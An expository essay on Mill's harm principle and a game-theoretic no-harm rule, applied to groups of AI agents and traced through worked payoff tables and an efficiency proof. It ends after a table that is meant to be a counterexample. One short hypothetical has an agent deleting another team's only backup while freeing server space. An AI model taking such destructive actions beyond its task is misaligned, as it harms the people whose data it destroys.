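# Mill's harm principle as a rule for groups of AI agents: does forbidding harm relative to a baseline keep outcomes Pareto efficient?

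## Mill's harm principle, Pareto efficiency and the side effects of AI agents

In political philosophy, the harm principle is the claim that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people. John Stuart Mill gave it this classic form in *On Liberty* (1859). Shaun Hargreaves Heap and Mehmet Ismail (2022), in *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games*, turned it into a rule for games, under which no player may leave another worse off than at some point of comparison. AI safety researchers limit their systems in a similar way. They compare what a system does with a baseline, usually one set by the developer, and discourage the system from making changes that its task did not call for. Both ideas apply when many AI agents (programs that pursue a task by choosing their own actions) share surroundings. Each agent may do its own job well while the group ends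 up with a result that could be changed to make every agent better off.

### Mill's principle and its forms

Mill wrote that "the only purpose for which power can be rightfully exercised" over people against their will is to prevent harm to others. Power here means both legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion, which Mill feared at least as much. A person's own good, physical or moral, does not justify such power, though others may still argue, plead and warn. Mill meant the principle for mentally competent adults, and excluded children and societies he thought unready for free discussion. He also left people free to affect others who had given "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". He based the principle on utility in a broad sense, not on abstract right.

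Mill thought people can also harm others by doing nothing. In his view, society may make a witness give evidence, and may hold someone responsible for not saving a life when saving it was plainly a duty. But he thought people should generally answer for the harm they do, with exceptions for failing to prevent harm only when the case is clear and grave.

Mill's harm principle concerns what society may do to a person. It neither states nor implies that each person must never harm anyone. The principle permits coercion in certain cases but doesn't require it, so a society could follow it fully while its members went on harming one another. Mill also gave reasons for society to hold back even when it may coerce, because control may produce worse evils than it prevents, or people may behave better when left to themselves.

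James Edwards's *Harm Principles* helps clarify the step from a limit on society to a duty on each agent. Edwards argues that the literature contains many harm principles under one name. Some have the form "x is permissible only if y", which Edwards calls a constraint. Mill's principle is a constraint in which x is coercion by society and y is that its purpose is to prevent harm. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg held a looser version, in which preventing harm is always a good reason for coercion but other reasons, such as preventing serious offence, may also justify it.

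The condition y also varies. A principle may require that a ban will probably prevent harm, that the banned conduct is harmful, or that the lawmaker aims to prevent harm. Edwards illustrates the difference with an intruder who naps in a stranger's bed and leaves without a trace. If only harmful conduct may be a crime, the law cannot punish this intruder. If the test is whether a ban prevents harm, the law may forbid all trespass, because some people who expect to trespass harmlessly would in fact cause harm.

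The no-harm rule keeps Mill's "only if" but makes x an agent's own action and y the requirement that the action leave nobody else worse off than at the reference point, the outcome against which the rule judges harm. These changes need a separate argument. Edwards sketches one defence of harm principles that starts from the legitimacy of the state, which may impose a duty only if breaking it would give some other person a grievance. He notes that this argument has no bearing on what private individuals may do. Collis Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, holds more generally that the principle does not itself explain individual rights and duties and is shorthand for a systematic moral theory. If so, a duty on each agent would have to come from that theory.

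Mill wrote that where society cannot enforce responsibility, the agent's own conscience should act as judge and protect the people whom nobody else protects. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, a reply to a recent reading of Mill by Mark Tunick, also quotes Mill's list of what society may require of everyone, which begins with not injuring certain interests of others. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail start instead from the courts, which in liberal societies spend much of their time deciding whether one person's use of freedom has harmed another. Court rulings are too few to settle every case in advance, so people have to apply the principle themselves, either because they expect a court to apply it or because they value the kind of freedom it defines. Their example is Nick Clegg, who explained Facebook's ban on Donald Trump by saying that people are free to act but not to inflict harm on others.

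That is a fair argument about people who live under liberal courts, but it is weaker for software, which has no such citizenship. An AI agent follows a no-harm rule because a developer has built or trained it to, and the developer has to justify that choice by its results.

Two disputes among Mill's readers affect what the rule should contain. The first is over whether society may interfere only with conduct that causes harm, a reading that goes back to D. G. Brown, or with any conduct when interfering prevents harm, as David Lyons holds. Lyons's reading easily explains why Mill would compel a rescue. The no-harm rule stays close to Brown's, since it forbids an agent to make others worse off but gives it no general duty to stop a third party from doing so.

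The second dispute is about consent. In *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, Ben Saunders proposes restating the principle in terms of non-consensual harm, whether to the person acting or to others. Mill allowed a bystander to hold back someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge long enough to warn them, although only the person crossing was at risk. Saunders explains that the walker doesn't know of the danger and so hasn't consented to it. He also distinguishes harm from wrong, since a person who agrees to a loss still suffers it but isn't wronged. Under his version, an agent could impose a loss that the other side had accepted. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail use a simpler test, counting any reduction in a player's payoff as a harm.

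### A limit on actions, as opposed to a goal

An agent might aim to reduce harm, so that less harm in the world is always better, or it might treat avoiding harm as a limit on its own actions. Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, called such a limit a side-constraint. The agent first rules out every action that would break the constraint, then picks the remaining action that best serves its goal.

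In Nozick's example, a mob enraged by a crime is killing and burning its way through part of a town, and punishing an innocent person would calm it. Under what Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimize the total number of rights violations, the innocent person should be punished. A side-constraint against punishing the innocent forbids this, even though more violations will follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives a starker case, in which a person may not kill someone even if that is the only way to stop a murderer from killing three others.

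Nozick defended limits that can lead to more of what they prohibit. He argued that people are separate, each with one life, and that no larger social being exists to enjoy the gain when one person is sacrificed for others. A developer can use such a limit without relying on this claim about persons, but then needs another reason for preferring a limit over a goal, such as a proof that the limit leads to efficient outcomes.

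Nozick also noticed that constraints and goals can be hard to tell apart. If an agent's goal gives infinite negative weight to "my violating someone's rights", the agent will behave as if it were under a constraint. He thought this a gimmick, and pointed to the mathematics of penalty functions, which replace a constrained problem with a series of unconstrained ones. AI developers face this choice in practice. They can either prohibit an action or subtract a penalty for it from the agent's reward, but if the penalty is finite, the agent can still do harm whenever the gain is large enough.

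The no-harm rule in Hargreaves Heap and Ismail is a side-constraint. Each player seeks their own highest payoff within the rule, much as shoppers in economic theory buy what they like best within a budget.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. Each combination gives one outcome. A payoff is a number that represents how well the player fares by its own standards, so it can reflect psychological or symbolic losses as well as money.

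Suppose the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, Row and Column, are software agents on one server. Cooperating means using the server sparingly, and defecting means taking as much of it as possible. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | CC: 3, 3 | CD: 1, 4 |
| **Row defects** | DC: 4, 1 | DD: 2, 2 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Row therefore does better by defecting whatever Column does, and since the game is symmetric, the same holds for Column. Players who reason this way both defect (DD) and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get at CC.

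DD is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where no player can gain by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. A player who switches alone from DD to cooperation drops from 2 to 1. In every other outcome, at least one player can gain by defecting instead. At CC either player can go from 3 to 4, and at CD or DC the lone cooperator can go from 1 to 2.

An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other available outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. Ordinary rational play leads to DD, which is inefficient because CC is better for both players. The other three outcomes are efficient. In CC, for example, one player can get more than 3 only if the other drops to 1.

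The other two outcomes, CD and DC, are also efficient. At CD, Column gets 4, the highest payoff in the game, so any other outcome would leave Column worse off. Row gets 1, the lowest payoff and less than Row gets at DD. The two payoffs add up to 5, compared with 6 at CC. An efficient outcome therefore need not divide payoffs equally or maximize their total, and moving from an inefficient outcome to an efficient one can make someone worse off. Efficiency only rules out outcomes where someone could gain without anyone else losing.

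Economists often treat the prisoner's dilemma as a reason for government to intervene by taxing or forbidding defection. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail think the dilemma alone does not justify this. Players who kept to a no-harm rule would reach an efficient outcome without help, so the reason to intervene is that people break the rule, or cannot agree on what counts as harm or on the reference point. They compare this to the economist Ronald Coase's view that externalities, the costs and benefits that one party's activity has for others, do not justify intervention unless the costs of striking a bargain are also significant.

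### Side effects, and why several agents make them harder to limit

A side effect of an AI system is a change that the system causes but its task did not call for. For example, an agent asked to free up space on a server may delete another team's only backup. This can happen even if the agent reasons correctly, because the instruction did not mention backups and an agent that aims only to follow the instruction has no reason to spare them. Since nobody can list everything that a system should leave alone, researchers have looked for a general measure of how much it disturbs its surroundings. That measure needs a baseline, such as the state of the server before the agent started, or the state it would have reached had the agent done nothing.

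In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents have side effects on each other. Defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, so when both defect, each is 1 worse off than if neither had. Suppose Row's developer takes mutual cooperation (CC), where each player gets 3, as the baseline and subtracts 0.4 from Row's reward for every unit that Column loses. While Column cooperates, defecting still earns Row 4 − 0.8 = 3.2, against 3 for cooperating, so Row defects. The penalty has to exceed 0.5 per unit before Row stops. A side-constraint against lowering Column's payoff below the baseline would rule out defecting however much Row gained from it.

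It is harder to tell what an agent changed when several are acting than when one acts alone, because the outcome depends on what all of them do. A server may run well with either of two agents on it but crash with both, and pollution, which Edwards mentions, may be harmful only when many people's acts combine. What would have happened without one agent also depends on how the others would have behaved, and they may be adjusting to it at the same time. The agents' tasks can also conflict, so that the change one agent was built to make counts as damage relative to another's task. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail face the same difficulty in games, where an outcome normally depends on several players' choices, and they have to add structure to the game before they can trace an outcome to one player's choice.

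Even when it is clear who did what, whether a player was harmed depends on the baseline. A payoff of 2 is a loss if the player would otherwise have had 3, and a gain if the player would otherwise have had 1. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail prove their efficiency result for any starting reference point among the outcomes of the game, but that reference point can move as the players make and reject proposals. The developer of an AI system typically sets the baseline beforehand. If each agent must avoid harming the others relative to a baseline, is the outcome they reach together efficient, and does it matter who chose the baseline?

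## How play under a no-harm rule proceeds from a reference point

In the usual prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at once, so neither brings about DD alone, and the table gives no earlier situation to compare it with. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail deal with both problems by starting play at one of the game's outcomes, which serves as the first reference point, and having the players act one at a time from there. They took this approach from the political scientist Steven Brams, whose 1994 book *Theory of Moves* analyses games in a similar way but without a ban on harm.

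### Staying, moving and passing

At any point, play is at one outcome, and the reference point may be a different one. On its turn, a player can move, stay or pass. A player who moves changes its own action while the others keep theirs, which takes play to a new outcome. In a two-player table, Row moves up or down and Column moves left or right. A player who stays proposes that the game end at the current outcome, and that outcome becomes the new reference point. A player who passes changes neither the current outcome nor the reference point.

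The game ends when two different players have stayed at the same outcome, which is then the result. It also ends if all the players pass in turn, in which case the result is the current reference point, even if play is at a different outcome. To prevent endless cycles, no player may choose the same action at the same outcome more than k times, where k is a whole number set in advance. Players can take turns in a regular or random order, as long as they all get about the same number of turns.

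The players receive payoffs only from the final outcome, not from the outcomes that play passes through. Brams and Ismail (2021), in *Every Normal-Form Game Has a Pareto-Optimal Nonmyopic Equilibrium*, make the same assumption and say that the moves may be physical or a thought experiment about what would follow. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail also compare play to bargaining, in which players make proposals that others accept or reject. Bargaining is the more natural reading for two agents that share a server, because if Row actually cut back its use of the server and waited for Column to respond, it would lose work in the meantime. The model leaves out that loss, so it fits agents that settle on a plan before acting.

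Hargreaves Heap and Ismail get the same general result if the game needs more than two stays to end, or if any one player can end it at the current outcome, provided the ban on harm also covers that decision. But letting one player end the game can change which efficient outcome play reaches.

### When a player may stay

Write u_j(a) for the payoff of player j at outcome a. The no-harm rule then says that player i may stay at a, when the reference point is b, only if

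u_j(a) ≥ u_j(b) for every player j other than i.

The condition does not include the staying player's own payoff, so a player may make itself worse off, and only its own interest stops it from doing so. A player also does not have to benefit anyone, since leaving the others' payoffs unchanged is enough.

Harm is always measured against the current reference point. Suppose the reference point gives Column 2 and Row stays at an outcome that gives Column 3. That outcome becomes the new reference point, and from then on Row may not stay anywhere that gives Column less than 3. A player's stay can raise, but never lower, the minimum that the rule guarantees to the others. The second of the two stays that end a game always satisfies the rule, because the first has already made that outcome the reference point.

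The no-harm condition doesn't apply to moves, because a move leads to an outcome that may be temporary, while a stay can make the outcome final. Suppose two agents, Row and Column, exchange files in an old format and get 2 each, and would get 4 each if both used a new one. If only one of them switches, it gets 1 and the other, which can no longer read the files, gets 0. A rule that covered moves would keep them in the old format, because whoever switched first would cut the other's payoff from 2 to 0. Under the actual rule, Row may switch first but may not stay at the resulting outcome, and Column then does best by switching too.

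This freedom is harmless only because the model counts just the final outcome. If an agent broke another agent's files for a week while moving to a better format, the damage during that week would be real, but the model would leave it out.

Each player chooses among the moves the rule allows by looking ahead to where play will end. A strategy is a complete plan that covers every turn the player might face, including turns that play never reaches. In a no-harm equilibrium, every choice in every player's strategy is the best one the rule allows, given how the others will respond. Removing the ban on harm from this definition gives what game theorists call a subgame perfect equilibrium. The players can find a no-harm equilibrium by working backwards from the last possible turns, but the amount of calculation grows quickly with the size of the game.

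Hargreaves Heap and Ismail prove that at least one no-harm equilibrium exists from every starting point. If no player is indifferent between two outcomes, all equilibria with the same starting point, k and order of turns end at the same outcome. The term "no-harm equilibrium" usually refers to that outcome.

Under the no-harm rule, the players do not care about one another. Row still prefers DC, where it gets 4, to CC, and gives up DC only if staying there would break the rule. Economists often explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma differently, by supposing that people value what others receive, usually preferring that others get more. This changes the payoffs themselves, and mutual cooperation can become a Nash equilibrium of the altered game.

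### The prisoner's dilemma from mutual defection

In the prisoner's dilemma between the two agents on one server, play starts at DD, Row goes first, and k is 1. The equilibrium play is as follows.

| Turn | Play stands at | Reference point | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | DD (2, 2) | DD | Moves to CD |
| Column | CD (1, 4) | DD | Moves to CC |
| Row | CC (3, 3) | DD | Stays, so CC becomes the reference point |
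| Column | CC (3, 3) | CC | Stays, and the game ends |

Row's opening move lowers its payoff from 2 to 1, but it makes sense given how play ends. On the last turn, Column could move from CC back to CD and get 4. But CC is now the reference point, and ending at CD would leave Row with 1 instead of 3. Column therefore cannot make CD the final outcome, and Row has no reason to, so Column stays at CC.

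One turn earlier, Row is at CC while the reference point is still DD. Row would like to move to DC and get 4, but it could not stay there, because Column would get 1 instead of the 2 it had at DD. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail add that moving to DC would only lead back to DD, where Row has already used the one switch to cooperation that k allows. Staying at CC gives Row 3 and harms nobody.

The decisive turn is Column's at CD. Column has its highest payoff there and would stop if it could, but the rule forbids it because Row gets 1 at CD and got 2 at the reference point. Passing doesn't help Column either, because Row won't choose to stay at CD when it can also pass and bring back DD, where it gets 2. The most Column can get is 3, which it gets by moving to CC.

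At DD, Row can foresee that switching to cooperation will lead to a payoff of 3. If Row didn't switch, Column could cooperate first by moving to DC, and Row would then be the player unable to stay there.

Brams's rules are simpler. The players take turns to switch actions, and the game ends as soon as a player declines to switch on their turn. Brams and Ismail apply these rules to a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. If Row moved from DD to CD, Column would stop there and take its 4. Row foresees this and doesn't move, so play that starts at DD stays at DD. Looking ahead is therefore not enough to get the players out of mutual defection. The no-harm rule changes the result because it stops Column from ending the game at CD.

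Brams and Ismail argue that play starting at CD goes to CC, because Row is about to move to DD and Column does better by moving to CC first. Under the no-harm rule, however, play that starts at CD also ends at CD.

### Games in which the rule changes less

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If both hunt stag, they get 4 each, and if both hunt hare, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, the one hunting stag gets 1 and the other gets 3. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, since a hunter who switches alone from either one gets less. Under the no-harm rule, they end up hunting stag together from every reference point. If they start with hares, Row can safely switch to stag, because Column may not stay at an outcome where Row gets 1. Column would want to switch anyway, since joining Row raises its payoff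 from 3 to 4.

In the hawk-dove game, two hawks fight and get 1 each, two doves share and get 3 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets 2. The Nash equilibria are the two outcomes in which one player plays hawk and the other plays dove. Each of these is also a no-harm equilibrium when play starts from it, and so is the outcome with two doves. If the reference point is two doves, neither player may switch to hawk and stay there, because the other would drop from 3 to 2.

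| Game | Nash equilibrium outcomes | No-harm equilibrium outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | (2, 2) | (3, 3), (1, 4), (4, 1) |
| Stag hunt | (4, 4), (2, 2) | (4, 4) |
| Hawk-dove | (4, 2), (2, 4) | (4, 2), (2, 4), (3, 3) |

In the stag hunt, the no-harm rule picks the best of the Nash equilibria. In hawk-dove, it adds an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium, and in the prisoner's dilemma, none of the outcomes under the rule are Nash equilibria. The rule therefore does not generally work by selecting the best Nash equilibrium.

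Brams's approach helps separate the effect of the rule from that of foresight, because its players are farsighted but not forbidden to harm each other. Brams and Ismail call the outcomes that such players reach or keep to nonmyopic equilibria. They count 57 distinct games in which two players have two actions each, rank the four outcomes without ties and disagree about which is best. Across all 57, the only inefficient nonmyopic equilibrium is mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Under their rules, then, foresight alone prevents inefficiency in nearly all of these very small games, and the no-harm rule makes a difference to efficiency only in the prisoner's dilemma.

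Elsewhere the rule can still change who gets what. Game 22 in Brams's numbering has these payoffs.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |

Brams and Ismail find that farsighted players end at (2, 4) wherever they start. From (3, 3), for example, Column moves right to (2, 4) and stops. If (3, 3) is the reference point, the no-harm rule blocks this move because it would reduce Row's payoff from 3 to 2, so play stays at (3, 3). Both outcomes are efficient. The rule protects Row's payoff of 3 only because play happened to start at (3, 3).

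### Three players and the order of turns

With more than two players, the result can depend on who goes first. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail illustrate this with a game in which Row chooses A or B, Column chooses C or D, and a third player, called Matrix, chooses between two tables, E and F. Each cell lists the payoffs of Row, Column and Matrix in that order.

| Matrix plays E | C | D |
|---|---|---|
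| **A** | 1, 6, 1 | 3, 1, 2 |
| **B** | 2, 7, 3 | 8, 8, 4 |

| Matrix plays F | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 2, 6 | 7, 5, 8 |
| **B** | 6, 3, 7 | 4, 4, 5 |

Play starts at (3, 1, 2), in the first table. Suppose the order of turns is Row, Column, Matrix. Row switches to B, which takes play to (8, 8, 4), the best outcome in the game for both Row and Column. Column stays, and (8, 8, 4) becomes the reference point before Matrix has had a turn. Matrix would prefer (4, 4, 5) and could move there, but it may not stay there or anywhere else in the second table, because Row never gets more than 7 in that table and Column never gets more than 5. So Matrix stays at (8, 8, 4) and the game ends.

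If Matrix instead goes first, then Column, then Row, from the same starting point, Matrix switches to F and play goes to (7, 5, 8), Matrix's best outcome. Column would prefer (8, 8, 4), where it gets 8, but only Matrix can bring play back to the first table. Matrix has no reason to do so, since it gets at least 5 everywhere in the second table and at most 4 in the first. The rule doesn't restrain Matrix either, because the reference point is still (3, 1, 2) and every outcome in the second table gives each player more than that. Column stays because 5 is the most it can get in that table, and Row stays because its best payoff there is 7.

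Both results are efficient, but going first raises Matrix's payoff from 4 to 8 and lowers Column's by 3 and Row's by 1. The order matters because the reference point moves during play. In the first order, Row and Column reach an outcome they like before Matrix can act, and that outcome becomes the standard for harm. A developer who used this procedure for a group of agents would have to choose an order of turns as well as a starting point, and neither the no-harm rule nor efficiency determines which order is right.

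### Amadae's criticism of game theory

The idea of adding a ban on harm to the prisoner's dilemma came from Amadae (2015), a critic of game theory. In *Prisoners of Reason*, Amadae argues that the theory, as people usually teach and apply it, considers only outcomes and so excludes promises, fair play and side-constraints. Amadae uses an extreme case from Richmond Campbell. If two prisoners both keep silent, each goes free with $1,000. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free with $10,000 and the other dies slowly under torture. If both confess, both die quickly but painfully. On the standard analysis, each should confess. Amadae replies that a classical liberal would keep silent if assured that the other would too, because condemning a stranger to torture for an extra $9,000 violates the no-harm principle.

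Amadae reports that game theorists answer this by saying payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about, so anyone who recoils from the torture has different payoffs and is not in a prisoner's dilemma. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail avoid the dispute by leaving the payoffs unchanged and adding the ban on harm as a separate rule. They credit Amadae with the conjecture that a no-harm principle would dramatically change what rational players do in the prisoner's dilemma. Hargreaves Heap found the conjecture plausible in a 2016 review of Amadae's book.

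The formal version differs from the original idea in two ways. First, the liberal in Amadae's example needs an assurance about the other prisoner, which someone alone in a cell does not have. In the game of turns the procedure provides it, since Row knows that Column cannot stop at CD. Second, the two versions measure harm differently. Amadae explains what is wrong with defection by comparing the victim's position with how things would have been if the two had never interacted. That benchmark stays fixed throughout play and need not be one of the game's outcomes, whereas the theorem's reference point is always an outcome and changes each time a player stays at a new one.

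Hargreaves Heap and Ismail first posted their paper in January 2021 and revised it in November 2022. The economics index EconPapers showed no citations of it in July 2025, and its sister index, IDEAS, still listed it only as a working paper in August 2026. Such indexes are incomplete, but no journal version or published reply has been found.

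## Why the outcome is Pareto efficient and what the proof assumes

*Liberalism, rationality, and Pareto optimality* (Hargreaves Heap and Ismail, 2021), the first version of the paper, stated three theorems about where play ends under the no-harm rule. In that version, a player could only move or stay. The 2022 revision added the choice to pass and proved the theorems again, for any repetition limit k and any order that gives the players about equally many turns.

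By the first two theorems, every starting point has a no-harm equilibrium and, if no player is indifferent between two outcomes, only one equilibrium outcome. An equilibrium exists because the repetition limit makes the game finite and players always have an allowed move, since the ban on harm doesn't apply to passing. The outcome is unique because, without ties, all of a player's best choices on a given turn lead to the same result.

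The third theorem is that an outcome is Pareto efficient if and only if it is a no-harm equilibrium. This holds because play that starts at an efficient outcome ends there, and play that starts anywhere else also ends at an efficient outcome.

Hargreaves Heap and Ismail compare the result with the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics. Roughly, the first is that a competitive market leads to an efficient result whatever people own before they trade, and the second is that it can produce any efficient result if people start out owning the right things. In the game, the reference point takes the place of what people own at the start. But the market theorems assume buyers and sellers who take prices as given, so nobody has to think about how anyone else will respond, and they don't cover how a market reaches equilibrium. The players in the game do affect one another, and the model represents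 their play turn by turn.

A no-harm equilibrium shares a weakness of markets, which can be efficient even when one person owns nearly everything. It can be as unequal as CD in the prisoner's dilemma, where Row gets 1 and Column gets 4.

### Nobody ends below the starting point

Suppose Row passes on every turn. Play can then end only at the initial reference point or at an outcome where another player has stayed. Every such stay must leave Row with at least its payoff at the reference point of that moment, so Row's payoff cannot fall below its initial level. Row can often do better than pass, but since passing is always possible, its best strategy gives it at least this much. The same reasoning applies to every other player.

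The argument works only if players can pass on every turn, however often they have passed before. This doesn't make the game endless, because a full round of passes ends it.

If there are no ties, no player gets the same payoff from two different outcomes, so play must end either at the starting point or at an outcome that is better for everyone. When the starting point is efficient, no outcome is better for everyone, so play ends where it began. This proves the first claim in the third theorem.

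Row's protection comes entirely from the restraint of the others. By keeping to the rule itself, Row protects everyone except Row.

From this minimum and efficiency, we can often tell where play will end without tracing the turns. In the prisoner's dilemma, play from DD has to end at an efficient outcome that gives each player at least 2, and only CC qualifies. Play can end at CD only if it starts there, because every other outcome gives Row more than 1. In hawk-dove, the two conditions allow play that starts with two hawks, who get 1 each, to end at any of the other three outcomes. Which one it reaches depends on the order of turns and the repetition limit. The first version of the paper has a three-player game with eight outcomes, of which only (8, 4, 5) and (7, 8, 8) are efficient. From (6, 1, 2), play ends at (8, 4, 5) if the first player starts and at (7, 8, 8) if either of the others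 does.

### Why play does not settle on an inefficient outcome

We still have to show that play from an inefficient starting point cannot stay there or end at another inefficient outcome. Suppose the reference point is b and some other outcome, a, is better for everyone. We reason backwards from a, setting aside the repetition limit for now.

If play stands at a, the player whose turn it is is allowed to stay, since all the others get more at a than at b. Staying makes a the reference point, and from then on everyone can secure at least their payoff at a by passing. By staying, this player therefore guarantees itself more than it would get at b. It may move instead if it sees a chance to do even better, but either way play won't end at b. Since b is still the reference point, any other result must be better than b for everyone.

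One turn earlier, a player could move to a, which leads to a result that this player prefers to b. Its best choice must be at least as good, so play from here does not end at b either, and again everyone gets more than at b. The same argument applies to each earlier player, back to the one whose turn it is at b. The players therefore never settle at b.

In the prisoner's dilemma, b is DD and a is CC, and getting from b to a takes one move by each player. In a larger game, the players can get from b to a if each player, on their turn, switches to the action they take at a, or passes if they are already taking it. The ban on harm never blocks this route because nobody stays before reaching a.

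The first player to leave b only has to expect a result that is better than b for that player. No one has to aim for a to benefit the others, and play doesn't have to end at a. Because harm is banned, a result that is better than b for one player can't be worse than b for another.

### The repetition limit

The limit k could invalidate this reasoning, because earlier turns might have used up the moves that lead from b to a. The appendix to the revised paper gives an argument meant to rule this out.

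With two players, equilibrium play cannot end at b if a gives both players more. Suppose it did. Play cannot have passed through a, because the player whose turn it was there could have stayed and secured more than b gives. So neither player has yet used a move that leads into a. When play first reaches b, neither player has used a move that leads away from b either. If b is not already the reference point, the player whose turn it is can make it so by staying. The ban on harm allows this, because play is going to end at b, so b cannot give anyone less than the earlier reference point did. With two players, getting from b to a takes at most one move away from b and one move into a, and both are still available. The player who stayed at b therefore ends up with more than b gives, which contradicts the assumption that play ends there.

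With three or more players, the route can also include intermediate moves, which earlier play may have used up. According to the appendix, play cannot have taken this route before. If it had, a player one move away from *a* would have moved to *a*, expecting the next player to stay there.

But the next player might not stay at a. Suppose the reference point at that earlier time gave everyone 1, while b gives everyone 2 and a gives everyone 3. The next player might move from a to an outcome that gives it 4 and the previous player only 1.5. The ban on harm allows this because 1.5 is more than the reference point's 1. The previous player, foreseeing this, would rather let play end at b. Once b is the reference point, the ban rules out any outcome that gives someone 1.5, but by then the intermediate moves may no longer be available.

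This is a gap in the written proof for three or more players. The theorem may still be true, since a counterexample would need players whose best play uses up every route to a. The gap closes if the count of repeated choices resets to zero whenever an outcome first becomes the reference point in a game. All moves are then available when b first becomes the reference point, so the backward argument works for any number of players. The game stays finite because it has finitely many outcomes and each can reset the count only once. This change would be easy to program into such a procedure for a group of agents.

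### Players without the ban, or without foresight

The paper also shows that foresight without the ban on harm does not guarantee a Pareto efficient outcome, as in this game from the first version.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |

Play starts at (1, 4) and Row goes first. Row moves down to (3, 2), and both players stay there, even though (4, 3) is better for both. To reach (4, 3), Column would have to move left to (2, 1) and rely on Row to move up. Row would refuse, because Column would then move from (4, 3) back to (1, 4), leaving Row with 1.

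The ban on harm changes this in two ways. If play starts at (1, 4), it ends there, because Row may not stay at (3, 2), which would cut Column's payoff from 4 to 2. If play starts at (3, 2), it ends at (4, 3), which is better for both players. Row can now safely move up, because Column may not go back and stay at (1, 4), where Row would have less than the 3 it started with.

Brams and Ismail prove that in every finite game without ties, farsighted players who face no such ban have at least one efficient equilibrium. Other equilibria of the same game may still be inefficient, as DD is. Yet in their count of small games, only the prisoner's dilemma had an inefficient equilibrium, which seems to conflict with the game above. The difference comes from a convention they add to the order of play. If one player is about to make a move that would lead to a poor result, and the other can get a better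 result for both by moving first, the other moves first. At (1, 4), Column would see that Row is about to go to (3, 2), and would move to (4, 3) instead. If the players have to wait their turn, Column may not get that chance.

The ban on harm isn't sufficient by itself either. In the next game, everyone's best outcome is (4, 4).

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
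| **Row plays bottom** | 1, 0 | 4, 4 |

Play starts at (2, 2). Column moves right to (0, 3), and Row foolishly stays there. The rule allows Row to stay because Column gains and only Row loses. Row's payoff at the reference point is now 0, so Row has given up the protection it had at 2. Column moves back to (2, 2), Row moves down to (1, 0), and Column stays there. The rule allows this too, because Row gets 1, which is more than its 0 at the reference point. Row also stays, and the game ends at (1, 0), where both players are worse off than at the start.

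By the rule's measure, the only harm either player did was to itself, and each loss lowered the minimum payoff that the other player had to leave it. Players who looked ahead would have ended at (4, 4) from any starting point. An agent that misjudges where play is heading may therefore lower its own minimum payoff, and the others may then take advantage of that without breaking the rule.

### Turns, game trees and information

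Every player also needs a chance to act. If only Row ever got a turn, play would stay at DD and never reach CC, because Row cannot make Column cooperate. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail describe a lottery that randomly draws the next player, but gives everybody one turn in each round before anyone gets another. The theorems hold for every order that this lottery can produce.

The proof also relies on the structure of a normal-form game, the kind that a payoff table can represent. Players move from one outcome in the table to another and can return to an outcome they have left. A game tree may not allow them to return. The paper gives an example of a tree in which play stops at (3, 2) although (4, 3) is available.

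This can happen in a simple tree where Row either ends the game at (3, 2) or hands over to Column, who then picks (4, 3) or (1, 4). If the reference point gives Row no more than 1, the rule allows Column to pick (1, 4), and Column will. Row foresees this and ends the game at (3, 2). In the game of turns, Row could have stayed at (3, 2), made it the reference point, and let play continue with its payoff of 3 secure. In the tree, accepting (3, 2) ends the game, so Row can't secure 3 and then try for more.

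This difference matters when steps are irreversible. An agent that deletes a file or sends a payment often cannot return to the earlier state, so its situation is more like a one-way tree than a table.

Each player also has to know the others' payoffs, to apply the rule and to predict how they will respond. The first version of the paper left open whether outcomes would still be efficient if players had incomplete information about the game. The revision also leaves open whether the result extends to games without a last turn.

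Finally, "efficient" means efficient among the outcomes in the table. Suppose three of them give the players (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and none of the others is better for both players than (4, 4). Then (4, 4) is efficient, and play that starts there stays there. But if payoffs measure how the players value risks, both would prefer a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), which is worth 5 to each on average. The procedure doesn't include coin tosses as choices, so it cannot reach this improvement.

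### Ties

For AI agents, the assumption that no player is ever indifferent may be the hardest to accept. Suppose Row can run a job by day or at night and gets 1 either way, while Column gets 1 if the job runs by day and 2 if it runs at night. If play starts with the job running by day, Row has no reason to change, and the equilibrium may be (1, 1), even though (1, 2) is better for Column and no worse for Row. Row might also switch to the night, so this starting point has two equilibria, one of which, (1, 1), is inefficient.

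Side effects often involve this kind of indifference. An agent whose task does not include someone else's interests may get the same payoff whether or not it serves them. The no-harm rule still prevents the agent from leaving others worse off than at the reference point, but the agent may pass up improvements it could make for them without lowering its own payoff.

Hargreaves Heap and Ismail say that, even with ties, an equilibrium always exists and every efficient outcome is an equilibrium. They also say that, from each starting point, at least one equilibrium is efficient, and that no equilibrium can be worse for everyone than some other outcome. The following game shows that the last claim is wrong.

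| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

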